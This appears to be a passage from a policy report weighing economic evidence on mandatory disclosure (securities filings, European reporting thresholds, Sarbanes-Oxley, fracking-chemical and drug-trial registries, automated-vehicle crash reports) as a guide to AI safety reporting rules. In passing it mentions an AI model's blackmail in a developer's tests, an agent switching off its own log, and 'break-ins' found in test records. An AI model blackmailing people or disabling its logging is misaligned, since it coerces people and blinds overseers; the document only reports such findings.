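Of the companies that either began filing or left, 76 per cent left, and the board lost more than half its companies. Companies that had filed all along made up about 27 per cent of the board before the rule and 62 per cent afterwards, assuming all of them stayed. *Will More Sunlight Fade the Pink Sheets?* (2006), a law review article, puts the number removed higher, at over 3,000, and says that most went to the Pink Sheets.

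The securities disclosure rule is the clearest case of a mandate rewarding firms that already disclose while driving others out. Existing filers had been paying for lawyers, accountants and auditors for years, so the rule added almost nothing to their costs. Firms that had not been filing had to start paying these costs or accept a worse market for their shares. Most chose the worse market, which suggests that their managers, at least, expected reporting to cost more than it was worth. Even the 826 that began reporting and stayed lost value around the rule change. Their shares became easier to trade, but investors apparently thought this did not make up for the expense.

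The reason the existing filers gained is less certain. The newcomers' accounts may have helped investors value similar companies, the kind of spillover Admati and Pfleiderer describe. The board's reputation may have improved once thousands of companies with no public accounts had left, or traders may have moved their money to the remaining shares. If information was the main cause, existing filers benefit most when many newcomers comply, but if the cause was reputation or reduced competition for investors' money, they benefit when newcomers leave and so have a selfish reason to support a demanding rule. Bushee and Leuz interpret the gains as a sign of positive spillovers, but the totals are not enough to identify which kind.

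The result also depends on the comparison group, which was small companies on the NASDAQ exchange. The rule took effect while technology shares soared and then collapsed, and the two groups may have reacted differently. The large number of departures is harder to attribute to these price swings, since companies that did not file had to leave.

For AI, the nearest equivalent of an existing filer is a developer that already publishes long safety reports. A law requiring similar reports from everyone would cost it little and would burden rivals that had published nothing. This gives some support to the suspicion that the developers that disclose the most want regulation to protect them from competitors. But a company that left the bulletin board lost only a convenient place to trade its shares and could keep selling its products. A developer that could not comply with a safety law might have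 to stop selling in that jurisdiction, so it would pay much more to stay.

### A second test in 2021

US regulators tried a similar rule two decades later. From 28 September 2021, an amended SEC rule barred dealers from publicly quoting the shares of companies without current public information. Those shares moved to the "Expert Market", where dealers may post only orders that customers bring them and the public cannot see the quotes.

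Bartlett and Honigsberg, in *When Disclosure Pays* (2025), followed more than 3,000 securities whose issuers were not disclosing when the SEC announced the rule. The issuers of about 800, again roughly a quarter, started disclosing in time. For the rest, the average number of dealers making a market fell from nearly six to fewer than three, and the share with both a buying and a selling price fell from about 90 per cent to under 15.

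Shares in the companies that complied rose by an average of 19.5 per cent relative to the market within three days of the companies first signalling that they would comply, and by 27 per cent within six days. The content of the accounts hardly seemed to matter, since Bartlett and Honigsberg found that shares in companies reporting larger losses than before rose about as much.

These increases can be reconciled with the new filers' losses in 1999 because the two studies measured investors' reactions at different stages. In 1999 investors were learning that a costly duty was coming, whereas in 2021 they already knew about the duty and were learning which companies would escape removal. Much of the 19.5 per cent increase may reflect relief that the shares would keep a public price. The increase shows that complying was better than being shut out, but gives little evidence on whether the companies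 would have been better off with no rule.

The companies that left were mostly small. OTC Markets' *Amended SEC Rule 15c2-11 Impact* (2021) counts 2,247 securities that moved to the Expert Market, which had accounted for less than 5 per cent of total dollar volume. OTC Markets operates the trading system and gains subscribers when companies disclose, so it has an interest in making the change look harmless. Still, a rule can evidently remove many firms without much affecting total trade. The number of firms removed matters more for competition in AI than it does in this market, because an AI developer with few sales this year may overtake the leader next year.

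### European thresholds, competition and innovation

All of this evidence concerns investors. Researchers have turned to Europe to study whether reporting changes competition between firms that sell similar products, because large companies there have to publish accounts even if their shares aren't traded. European directives set the general scheme, but each country chooses its own size thresholds, based on assets, sales and number of employees. Companies below the thresholds can publish much less and avoid an audit.

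Breuer's *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-Wide Resource Allocation?* (2021) used these differences between countries. Suppose one country requires full accounts from firms with 50 or more employees and another from firms with 20 or more. The difference hardly matters in an industry of tiny shops, but if most firms in an industry have between 20 and 50 employees, nearly all of them report in the second country and few do in the first. Breuer applied each country's thresholds to the same standard distribution of firm sizes for each industry, so that the resulting measure reflects the rules and is not distorted by firms that shrink to avoid them.

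Breuer found that wider public reporting made product markets more competitive and spread the ownership of firms more widely. A firm considering entering an industry can see from its rivals' accounts where profits are high, and outside investors can judge a firm without knowing its owners personally. But Breuer did not find that resources moved to more productive firms, which one might expect if competition were working well. Compulsory audits, by contrast, seemed to act as a fixed cost that discouraged smaller firms from entering.

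Breuer's study is the most direct evidence that disclosure can erode an incumbent's position. Its main weakness is hard to avoid because most data on private companies come from the accounts that the rules require them to file. When a country lowers its reporting threshold, existing competitors appear in the data for the first time, so an industry can look more competitive even if it has not changed. Breuer's design reduces this problem but probably cannot remove it. Governments may also choose their thresholds with their own industries in mind.

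In *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, a working paper that first appeared in 2019, Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke studied how mandatory reporting affects innovation. They used the same European thresholds, along with the start of enforcement in 2007 in Germany, where many private companies had ignored the duty to publish their accounts. Fewer firms innovated where more of them had to publish. Competitors, suppliers and customers learned something from the accounts, but not enough to offset the lost innovation, and the innovation that remained was concentrated in a few large firms in each industry.

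Ordinary accounts can discourage innovation even though they contain no designs or formulas. If a company has a single product, annual sales of €10 million and a profit of €4 million, every competitor can see from its accounts that the product has a 40 per cent margin and is worth copying. A conglomerate that sells the same product can report it together with its other products, in total sales of €1 billion, so competitors can't see the margin. The same disclosure rules therefore impose a much higher proprietary cost on the small specialist, which has less reason to develop the next product.

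Enforcement in Germany began shortly before the financial crisis, which also affected research spending, and this weakens the German evidence. The comparison between countries does not depend on that date, so the two tests support each other to some extent.

According to the European studies, mandatory disclosure exposes incumbents' profits to newcomers but also makes small firms less willing to innovate. Whether the leader ends up weaker depends on which effect is larger in its industry. In AI, small specialist firms would not necessarily suffer more than large ones, because a safety report usually describes one model in detail. A large company such as Google can hide a single product's profits in its totals, but it cannot hide a model's problems that way. A smaller developer may even find more to copy in such a report than its larger rivals do.

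### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost firms of different sizes

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Its most disputed part, Section 404, concerns internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. A company must disclose serious weaknesses in its controls, and an outside auditor must attest to the controls. After several delays, the auditor requirement came to apply only to companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) of at least $75 million.

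Comparing audit fees before and after the law would overstate its cost, because worried investors would have demanded more auditing after the scandals anyway. Iliev avoided this problem in 2010 by comparing companies just above the $75 million threshold with companies just below it. Both groups faced the same worried investors, but only the companies above the threshold had to follow the rule. He estimated that the rule raised audit fees by 86 per cent, or about $530,000, for the average company in his sample.

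That sum is about 0.7 per cent of a $75 million float, and the company pays it every year. Surveys of companies suggest that costs grow much more slowly than size, so the largest companies pay proportionately less. If costs rose in proportion to size, a company a hundred times larger would pay an extra $53 million. Iliev's figure applies only to companies near the threshold, and it predates a simpler auditing standard that probably made compliance cheaper.

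Some companies responded by leaving the stock market. In 2004, 114 companies filed the form US law requires for going private, and *Will More Sunlight Fade the Pink Sheets?* reports that 44 of them listed high compliance costs as a reason and gave an estimate. These statements alone are weak evidence, since managers may blame regulation for a decision they made for other reasons.

DeFond and Lennox found in 2011 that many small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the Act, and that those that left had done lower-quality work than those that stayed. Customers may have gained from the higher average quality, but they also had fewer auditors to choose from. The AI industry has only a handful of outside evaluators, and demanding rules for them could reduce their number before the market has had time to grow.

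Many feared that the law would make managers cautious, but there is modest evidence that audited disclosure does not make companies experiment less, at least those near the $75 million line. In 2013, Albuquerque and Zhu compared companies on either side of that line and found that those subject to Section 404 spent more on research and development, and that their shares were slightly easier to trade. They also showed that the fall in American investment, which studies had found by comparing American companies with foreign ones, began in 1999, three years before the Act.

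Relief from disclosure can also cost companies money. The JOBS Act of 2012 let most newly listed companies publish two years of audited accounts instead of three and delay some later duties. Guttentag cites Berdejo (2015), who found that the direct costs of going public did not fall. Underpricing, the amount by which a share's first market price exceeds the price at which the company sold it, rose from 14.5 to 24 per cent. A company selling $50 million of shares would thus leave $12 million to the first buyers instead of about $7 million. Investors seem to have demanded a discount because they knew less. The Act may not explain the whole increase, since companies choose when to list and underpricing varies with investor sentiment.

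How companies release information also affects firms differently. Since October 2000, the SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure has forbidden companies to give important news privately to favoured analysts and investors before telling the public. Most studies suggest that this gave investors more equal access to information, but small companies lost some coverage from analysts, who could no longer gain an advantage by following them. One study found that small companies' cost of raising capital rose, while another found no significant change. The regulation took effect during a stock market crash and shortly before several accounting scandals, so its effect is hard to isolate. The experience still lends some support to the Frontier Model Forum's argument that developers will share less if they have to make private exchanges public.

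### What firms reveal by staying small

Audit fees omit much of the cost of a reporting rule, such as managers' time or the benefit to rivals. Economists can estimate the total cost from how firms behave near a threshold. If an expensive rule takes effect at a certain size, some firms will stay just below that size, and economists call the resulting unusual cluster bunching.

Suppose that without the rule, 100 companies would have a float between $70 million and $75 million, and another 100 would have one between $75 million and $80 million. With the rule, researchers count 130 in the lower band and 70 in the upper one, so about 30 companies have apparently limited their growth to avoid it. Now suppose that, before compliance costs, growing to a float of $76 million would make a company's owners $0.5 million richer, and growing to $78 million would make them $1.5 million richer. If companies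 that could have reached $76 million stay below $75 million, their owners are giving up $0.5 million and so must expect the rule to cost them more than that. If companies that could have reached $78 million do so, their owners must expect the rule to cost less than $1.5 million.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) applied this reasoning to American companies in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*. They found companies bunching below several public-float thresholds that regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012. They used the extent of the bunching to estimate that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company 4.1 per cent of its market value. For a company worth $500 million, that is about $20 million.

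The cost affected private companies' decisions to list more than listed companies' decisions to leave. Bartlett and Honigsberg cite an SEC commissioner's figures showing that the number of listed US companies fell from about 8,000 in 1996 to around 4,200 in 2022. Ewens and his co-authors conclude that rising regulatory costs explain only a small part of this decline. So a rule can be expensive enough to change some firms' decisions without being the main reason an industry has few firms.

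Their estimate relies on an assumption about how many firms of each size there would have been without the thresholds, and it also depends on how easily firms can adjust their size. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman reported in 2009 that companies trying to stay under $75 million invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. Cutting investment is a real loss to the economy, whereas moving shares to insiders mostly just changes who owns them. Many firms will bunch below a threshold even when the rule costs little if they can do so cheaply through changes like that, but few will bunch even under a costly rule if they cannot control their size precisely. AI laws whose thresholds depend on computing power may be especially prone to bunching, because developers decide in advance how much to use.

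Bunching measures only a rule's burden on the firm, including any embarrassment its managers want to avoid, and not the rule's benefit to the public. In these data, a developer that stayed just below a threshold to hide a dangerous fault would look the same as one that stayed there to save on legal fees.

### Levelling competition and raising costs

Requiring firms only to publish safety reports would probably threaten a leader more than also requiring expensive outside checks, since audits seemed to be what discouraged small firms in Breuer's data. But unchecked reports are much less useful. Public funding for evaluators, or fees that rise with revenue, could spread the cost of checking more fairly.

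In the bulletin board case, the existing filers did better and the average quality of information on the board improved, largely because most of the companies that disclosed nothing had moved somewhere with weaker rules. A regulator looking only at the firms still on the board would have seen a success. If an AI law led careless developers to keep their best models for internal use, or to sell from another country, reports from the developers that remained would look just as reassuring.

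None of these studies measured early-mover advantage. The firms that gained in 1999 were early to disclose, but they may have been early or late with their products. The findings come from markets with hundreds or thousands of firms, while the AI frontier has only a few. The departure of one AI developer could therefore matter more than 2,600 departures from the bulletin board.

Financial accounts differ from safety information in ways that affect the comparison. Accounts follow common standards and appear on a regular schedule, in good years and bad, so publishing them does not single a company out. Incident reports appear only when something has gone wrong, and there is still no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous a model is. Accounts reveal where a company makes money, whereas a detailed safety report may explain how to repair a fault or get past a safeguard.

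Investors rely on company accounts and lose money if the accounts are false, so share prices are a fair first measure of whether a financial disclosure rule works. Share prices would be a poor measure for AI safety because much of the harm falls on people who own no shares, so a safety mandate could reduce a developer's value and still be worth having.

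## Gas drilling and drug trials: when safety disclosure teaches competitors

A company's accounts show competitors where it makes money, but some safety rules make companies publish technical information that competitors can use directly. AI developers cite this proprietary cost. Two industries have had such rules long enough for researchers to study their effects. Since about 2010, US states have required oil and gas drillers to name the chemicals they pump underground. A 2007 federal law requires drug developers to register their clinical trials and post the results.

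### What drillers have to publish

In hydraulic fracturing, a well's operator pumps millions of gallons of fluid into shale at a pressure high enough to crack the rock and let gas or oil flow out. The fluid is mostly water, with sand or similar grains to hold the cracks open. The rest, at most a few per cent, is chemicals that reduce friction, prevent corrosion and serve other purposes. The best mixture depends on the rock. The chemicals cost little compared with the whole operation but can greatly change how much gas a well produces. Some are toxic, and people living near wells feared that they would leak into drinking water.

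*Learning by Viewing?*, a working paper by Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2018), counts 18 states that had passed disclosure laws by 2015. The laws are nearly identical. An operator must report each ingredient's name, identification number and concentration, along with the supplier and the well's location, depth and water volume. Many states require or allow operators to file these reports with FracFocus, a public online registry. Almost every state lets operators withhold an ingredient as a trade secret.

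A completed disclosure form is nearly a recipe for the mixture used in a well. Operators in Pennsylvania already had to report how much gas each well produced, so disclosure let competitors see both the mixture and the result. Operators usually did not patent their mixtures. In a survey that Fetter and colleagues cite, research managers at petroleum companies thought secrecy effectively protected 57 per cent of their process innovations, and patents 37 per cent.

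### Whether operators copied each other

Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare view of what gas drillers were doing before they had to disclose it publicly. From February 2011 operators had to tell the state regulator which chemicals they used, but competitors had little access to the forms. Visitors had to book an appointment weeks ahead and could read about 25 documents a day, and some electronic copies appeared 18 months late. In April 2012 the state began requiring operators to post the information on the public registry. Fetter and colleagues obtained earlier forms through public-records requests and other means, and assembled data on 4,862 wells. They also knew when each form went online, so they could tell which mixtures an operator could have seen before it fractured a new well.

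They first measured how alike the mixtures in any two wells were. Let A be the share of the first mixture made up of chemicals that the second well also used, and B the same share for the second mixture. The similarity score is

s = AB / (A + B − AB)

If the shared chemicals make up 80 per cent of one mixture and 50 per cent of the other, the score is 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.44. Two wells with no chemicals in common score 0, and two with exactly the same chemicals score 1.

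The similarity scores alone are weak evidence of copying. Across 11.8 million pairs of wells, pairs with different operators scored almost 0.2 lower than pairs with the same operator. That gap narrowed by 0.009 to 0.013, or only about 5 to 7 per cent, if the earlier mixture was public in time for the later operator to see it. In another of the paper's calculations, which covered only pairs with different operators and known fracturing contractors, visible mixtures were slightly less alike than hidden ones. Sharing a contractor raised similarity by about 0.1, so operators seem to have learned much more from each other through the firms they hired than from the registry.

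The evidence on productivity is better. For each new well, Fetter and colleagues calculated how closely its mixture resembled those used in other operators' recent wells, giving more weight to operators whose wells produced more gas. They calculated separate scores for mixtures that were public at the time and mixtures that were not, then compared both scores with the gas each well produced per foot in its first six months, allowing for fluid volume, region, gas prices and the operator's general productivity.

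Wells did better when their mixtures resembled those that productive rivals had made public. For an otherwise average well drilled by one operator, Hunt, in the north-east of the state, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this resemblance score was associated with a 29 per cent increase in gas per foot, from 403,000 to 520,000 cubic feet. Resemblance to mixtures that were still hidden made no detectable difference, although it should have helped too if the whole industry had simply been converging on better mixtures.

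But it is also puzzling, since a well should produce the same amount of gas whether or not its engineers know that someone else has used the mixture. In a later, unfinished draft, Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021) suggest that the explanation is the location information on the forms. The shale in north-eastern Pennsylvania is harder than in the south-west, and wells whose mixtures resembled a successful one did better only when the operator could see that the earlier well was in the same region. If so, a recipe is worth much more to a competitor who knows the conditions in which it worked. The draft does not claim that disclosure caused the productivity gains. In the earlier version, the estimated benefit was about two-fifths smaller after the researchers allowed for how much gas lay under each well.

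### Fewer experiments at the top

An operator has less reason to pay for trials of new mixtures if competitors can copy the successful ones. To look for this effect, Fetter and colleagues sorted the previous 1,000 wells into clusters with similar mixtures and counted a new well as experimental if it fitted none of them. They kept the number of comparison wells fixed because a mixture looks less novel when it is compared with more wells. The share of wells that were experimental fell from 6.6 per cent before public disclosure to 3.8 per cent afterwards.

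| Operators, by productivity | Experiments as share of their wells, before | After | Other operators' wells that followed these experiments, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 7.4% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second quarter | 4.9% | 1.5% | 0.03% | 0.21% |
| Third quarter | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.18% | 0.56% |
| Highest quarter | 10.3% | 3.5% | 0.06% | 0.64% |

The most productive operators cut their experiments by about two-thirds, while other operators became roughly ten times as likely to follow the ones these leaders still ran. This is what one would expect if disclosure was eroding the leaders' advantage. But the least productive operators, whom nobody copied, cut their experiments even more sharply.

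Copying may not explain the whole decline, since operators may have needed fewer trials as they learned what worked in Pennsylvania's shale. The data from before public disclosure also cover only seven months and 38 experiments. Some of the missing experiments may have continued undetected, because the paper's chemical data cover only ingredients that operators named. If an operator began to withhold its most unusual ingredient as a trade secret, its mixture would look more ordinary.

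Good mixtures spread faster, but there were fewer new ones. Fetter and colleagues do not estimate whether society gained or lost overall.

### Whether the water got cleaner

The rules were meant to protect people and the environment, and there is good evidence that they did. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, examined 325,351 surface-water measurements taken in 16 states between 2006 and 2019. They tracked four salts that occur in high concentrations in wastewater from fractured wells. Because states adopted their rules at different times, the researchers could compare river catchments with fractured wells to nearby ones without, before and after each rule took effect.

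Concentrations of four salts fell by 9 to 14 per cent after disclosure became mandatory, although the fall in bromide was generally not statistically significant. Concentrations normally jump between three and six months after drilling starts, when a new well brings up large amounts of wastewater, and this jump shrank by 22 per cent. Spills and leaks also became less likely. Operators drilled slightly fewer new wells, but output per well did not change, so most of the improvement came from cleaner operation.

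The researchers tested whether other changes around the time states adopted disclosure rules could explain the improvement. It remained after they allowed for other regulations on wastewater and drilling. They found no similar fall in other kinds of water pollution, or in pollution where there was only conventional drilling, which the rules did not cover.

Bonetti and colleagues attribute the improvement to public pressure. Local news coverage, protests and volunteering for anti-fracking groups increased shortly after the rules took effect. Pollution fell more where there was a local newspaper or environmental group, and where publicly traded companies owned more of the wells. No law fined operators for what they disclosed, but embarrassment seems to have discouraged careless operation.

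The salts come up with the wastewater and don't make one operator's mixture better than another's. A rule requiring only the operator's name, the location and the most hazardous ingredients might therefore have achieved much of the same improvement while revealing less to competitors. But naming toxic chemicals may have attracted the newspapers in the first place. Comparing the states in the study can't settle this, because their laws all required much the same information.

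### How a trade-secret exemption became routine

Operators used the trade-secret exemption heavily from the start. The US Environmental Protection Agency analysed more than 39,000 early forms and found that 70 per cent withheld at least one chemical, according to Inside Climate News' *Fracking Companies Keep 10% of Chemicals Secret, EPA Says*. A later Harvard study of 96,000 forms found that withholding had increased since 2013, according to the same outlet's *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*.

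The registry tried to solve the problem with a different form. A traditional form lists each product with its ingredients, so a competitor can see what is in a particular corrosion inhibitor, for example. FracFocus's "systems approach" lists the products in one place and all the ingredients in another. This shows the public every chemical in the well without making it easy for competitors to tell which product each one belongs to.

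Early results were encouraging. *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) found that operators withheld an ingredient on 56 per cent of the forms they chose to file in the new format, compared with 91 per cent of traditional forms. In 2016 the registry made the new format the default.

| Period | Traditional forms withholding an ingredient | New-format forms withholding an ingredient |
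|---|---|---|
| Before April 2016 (new format optional) | 91% | 56% |
| July to September 2016 | 93% | 76% |
| October to December 2018 | 85% | 88% |

The advantage disappeared within about two years. The first users were probably operators who were willing to disclose anyway, so their forms were weak evidence of how the format would affect everyone else. The same caution applies to any AI reporting template that the most open developers try first. The result also casts doubt on operators' explanation for their secrecy. If they had withheld information mainly because they feared reverse engineering, a format designed to prevent it should have had a lasting effect.

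Underhill, Allison and colleagues (2024), in *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids*, found that the share of disclosure forms with at least one trade secret rose from 79.3 per cent in 2014 to 87.5 per cent in 2022. Their figures are not directly comparable with those of Trickey and colleagues, who also counted invalid entries as withheld. On forms with secrets, companies most commonly withheld 10 to 25 per cent of the entries, so these forms may still disclose a lot. But a withheld ingredient may be the toxic one, and researchers cannot test well water for a chemical whose name they don't know.

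Underhill and colleagues point out that companies have wide discretion over what counts as a secret, with little or no state oversight. A patent applicant has to show that an invention is new, whereas an operator can often write "proprietary" on the form. When an exemption is easy to claim and nobody checks the claim, a firm has no reason to limit its claims to real secrets.

These exemptions complicate the other findings. Operators apparently learned from each other, and the water became cleaner, even though most forms were incomplete. A stricter law might have helped operators learn more from each other and made the water cleaner still.

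### The duty to report drug trials

Drug developers have a stronger motive to hide results, because a single bad trial can ruin a product. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit that accused it of suppressing trial results. The results showed that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children (Sim and Detmer, 2005, *Beyond Trial Registration*). Cases like this led to demands for a public register of all trials.

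The 2007 law requires developers to register most trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a federal registry, and generally to post results within a year of finishing data collection on the main outcome. Detailed regulations, issued in 2016, took effect in January 2017. The duty applies even if the drug never reaches the market or the results are bad, according to National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026).

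The registry requires much less technical detail than a fracturing form. *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026) lists the contents: the number of participants and dropouts, participants' characteristics, main and secondary outcomes, statistical tests, and harmful side effects. A competitor learns whether the drug worked and what harm it caused, but not how to manufacture it. Developers also don't have to report Phase 1 drug trials, the first small tests in people, so they can keep their earliest results private.

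Compliance was poor at first. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41 per cent of them on time and 64 per cent by the end of the study. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, so commercial secrecy was evidently not the only obstacle. Some sponsors may have lacked the staff to do the paperwork.

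The latest official figure is only a little better. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reports that in April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, announced that 29.6 per cent of the trials it thought very likely to be covered had no posted results. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results and said they had an ethical duty to publish results regardless of the effect on their share price. By then the FDA had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

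Enforcement has been light, even though more than 3,000 trials appear to be missing results. The FDA can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which may lead to fines or prosecution, but DeVito and colleagues found that it had not fined anyone in the first years of the new regulations. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported in November that the latest notices had gone to Duchesnay and Addex the month before.

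Yet even a weakly enforced duty may increase reporting. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials almost entirely outside the US law. In October 2020, about 90 per cent of those that had finished long enough ago to report results had none on the registry, three times the FDA's figure for covered trials. The comparison is rough, because British universities had little reason to use an American registry and may have published elsewhere. Registry figures can miss published results even in the US. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 46 per cent of trials completed at seven universities between 2014 and 2017 had results in the registry, but 69 per cent had a journal article.

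### Why registration comes before results

In Dye's model, a firm with bad results can pretend that it never ran the test, but a drug developer that has registered a trial cannot, because anyone can see that the results are overdue. Registration also makes monitoring easy. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford University keeps a public list of late trials, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, because the FDA does not publish one.

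Advance registration also stops researchers from choosing the most flattering outcome after seeing the data. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large, publicly funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare that outcome in advance, only 2 (8 per cent) did.

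Some of this change may have other causes. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over the period, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and developers may already have found the easiest treatments. The comparison is also evidence about early registration rather than the 2007 duty to post results. But the drop is very large and suggests that a list of favourable test results means little unless readers know which tests the developer planned. An AI developer that registered its safety tests before running them would find it harder to leave out the ones its model failed.

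### Failures and recipes

Competitors can avoid repeating a mistake if they read that a drug failed, and they can copy a better fracturing fluid if they read how to make it. The two kinds of disclosure affect the firm that paid for the research differently.

Suppose a leader's experiments cost $10 million each and succeed half the time. A success is worth $30 million if competitors cannot copy it and $15 million if they can. Without disclosure, an experiment earns $5 million on average (half of $30 million, minus $10 million). If the law makes the leader publish its successful recipes, an experiment loses $2.5 million on average, so the leader stops experimenting. If the leader has to publish only its failures, a success is still worth $30 million and the average remains $5 million.

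Publishing news of failed projects can still shorten the leader's head start. Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) studied how drug developers responded to news that a competitor's project had failed. A competitor's exit gives the remaining firms a reason to continue, because it leaves them more of the market. But firms became more than twice as likely to abandon their own project if the failed drug treated the same disease with the same technology, so they evidently took the failure mainly as a warning about the science.

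News of a competitor's failed trial probably saves money and spares patients from pointless trials, though it may also lead a firm to drop a drug that would have worked. Krieger's evidence concerns failures that became known, whether or not the law required reporting, so it does not measure the effect of the 2007 law. That law is hard to evaluate because it covered nearly all later-stage trials at once, leaving few comparable developers outside it.

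Disclosing results can discourage exploration even when the disclosure doesn't explain the method. *Secrecy Rules and Exploratory Investment*, by Covert and Sweeney, analyses two firms deciding whether to invest when each can learn from the other's returns. If the law reveals more about those returns, each firm has more reason to let the other invest first, but if it reveals less, firms more often decide without useful information that someone else already has. In Choi and colleagues' model of AI releases, firms have a similar incentive to wait.

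Regulators can sometimes disclose a product's failure without revealing how to make it. In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 letters explaining why it had rejected drugs, often with redactions to protect intellectual property. An analyst told BioSpace that companies could no longer easily misrepresent why a drug was rejected, because the published letter would show the actual reasons. RAPS's *Expert* reports that Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argues that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the agency's own rules. The publication also raises the concern that companies will speak less freely to the regulator.

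AI safety reports are closer to drug-trial results than to fracturing forms. They mostly describe what a developer tested and how the model behaved, and Wan and colleagues found that they seldom give enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Anthropic's blackmail finding, for example, gave other developers a reason to check their own models but didn't show them how to build better ones. The copying Fetter and colleagues describe is therefore a poor guide to what a developer would lose by publishing a typical safety report.

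The risk is greater when a report explains the cause of a fault or how the developer fixed it. "The agent switched off its log in 3 per cent of tests" only describes a failure, but a list of the training data and settings that fixed it gives competitors a method to copy, which may make their products better as well as safer. Public test scores already show how capable each model is, just as Pennsylvania's production records showed how much gas each well yielded, so competitors could quickly match a published training method to its results.

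The first AI reporting laws also allow developers to redact trade secrets. A blanket exemption could let developers hide failures as well as technical methods, just as drilling companies can hide both toxic and commercially valuable ingredients by listing them as "proprietary" on fracturing forms. Lawmakers could require developers to publish every failure and let them redact only how they fixed it. A regulator would see the full text and could reject unjustified redactions.

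## Crash reporting for automated vehicles

Companies that build self-driving cars are in much the same position as frontier AI firms. There are few of them, they change their software often, and one frightening failure can turn the public against the whole industry. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required them to report crashes. The requirements are nearly the same for every firm, but the public learns far more about some firms than others.

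### What the federal order requires

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. Before then, its information about crashes involving automated vehicles was limited and varied by manufacturer, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, does all the driving, at least in certain places or conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as the Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving" software that Tesla sells to car owners, steers and controls speed while a human driver pays attention throughout.

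The order applies only to the companies it names, which include carmakers such as Ford, suppliers such as Nvidia, and small start-ups. They must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash or during it. The deadlines below come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
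|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, if the company's vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

A company must report a crash only if it receives notice of the crash, and the deadline runs from that moment. A news story or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not verified the facts.

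NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The latest version, in force since 16 June 2025, eased the requirements. Companies no longer have to report some severe crashes within one day, or file every month even when they have nothing new. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the $1,000 threshold is also new, and that generally only one company now has to report a crash involving several. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that the order's basic structure survived. Still, the changes make it risky to compare totals from before and after June 2025. The order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

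### Why the safer firm can report more crashes

A robotaxi operator usually knows about a crash at once, because it owns the car and the car transmits detailed data. The maker of a privately owned car with a simpler system may find out only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. NHTSA therefore warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes simply because it detects more of them.

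NHTSA also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a financial analyst's newsletter, counts more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and its smaller competitor Zoox since 2021, compared with 43 crashes of Tesla robotaxis since July 2025. These totals are almost useless for judging which cars are safer, because Waymo has run a much larger service for much longer.

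Suppose firm A's cars crash half as often per mile as firm B's, but they drive five times as many miles and A detects nearly all of their crashes.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 50 million | 10 million |
| Crashes that meet the reporting criteria | 100 | 40 |
| Crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Share of crashes the firm learns about | 95% | 40% |
| Reports filed | 95 | 16 |
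| Reports per million miles | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Firm A files almost six times as many crash reports as Firm B. Firm A also looks worse per mile driven, because Firm B misses most of its own crashes. Comparing only crashes that deploy an airbag or put someone in hospital would help, since those are harder to miss.

The same distortion could affect AI incident reports. Anthropic found its July break-ins only by searching its old test records. A ranking of developers by number of reported incidents would have put it below a competitor that had never searched.

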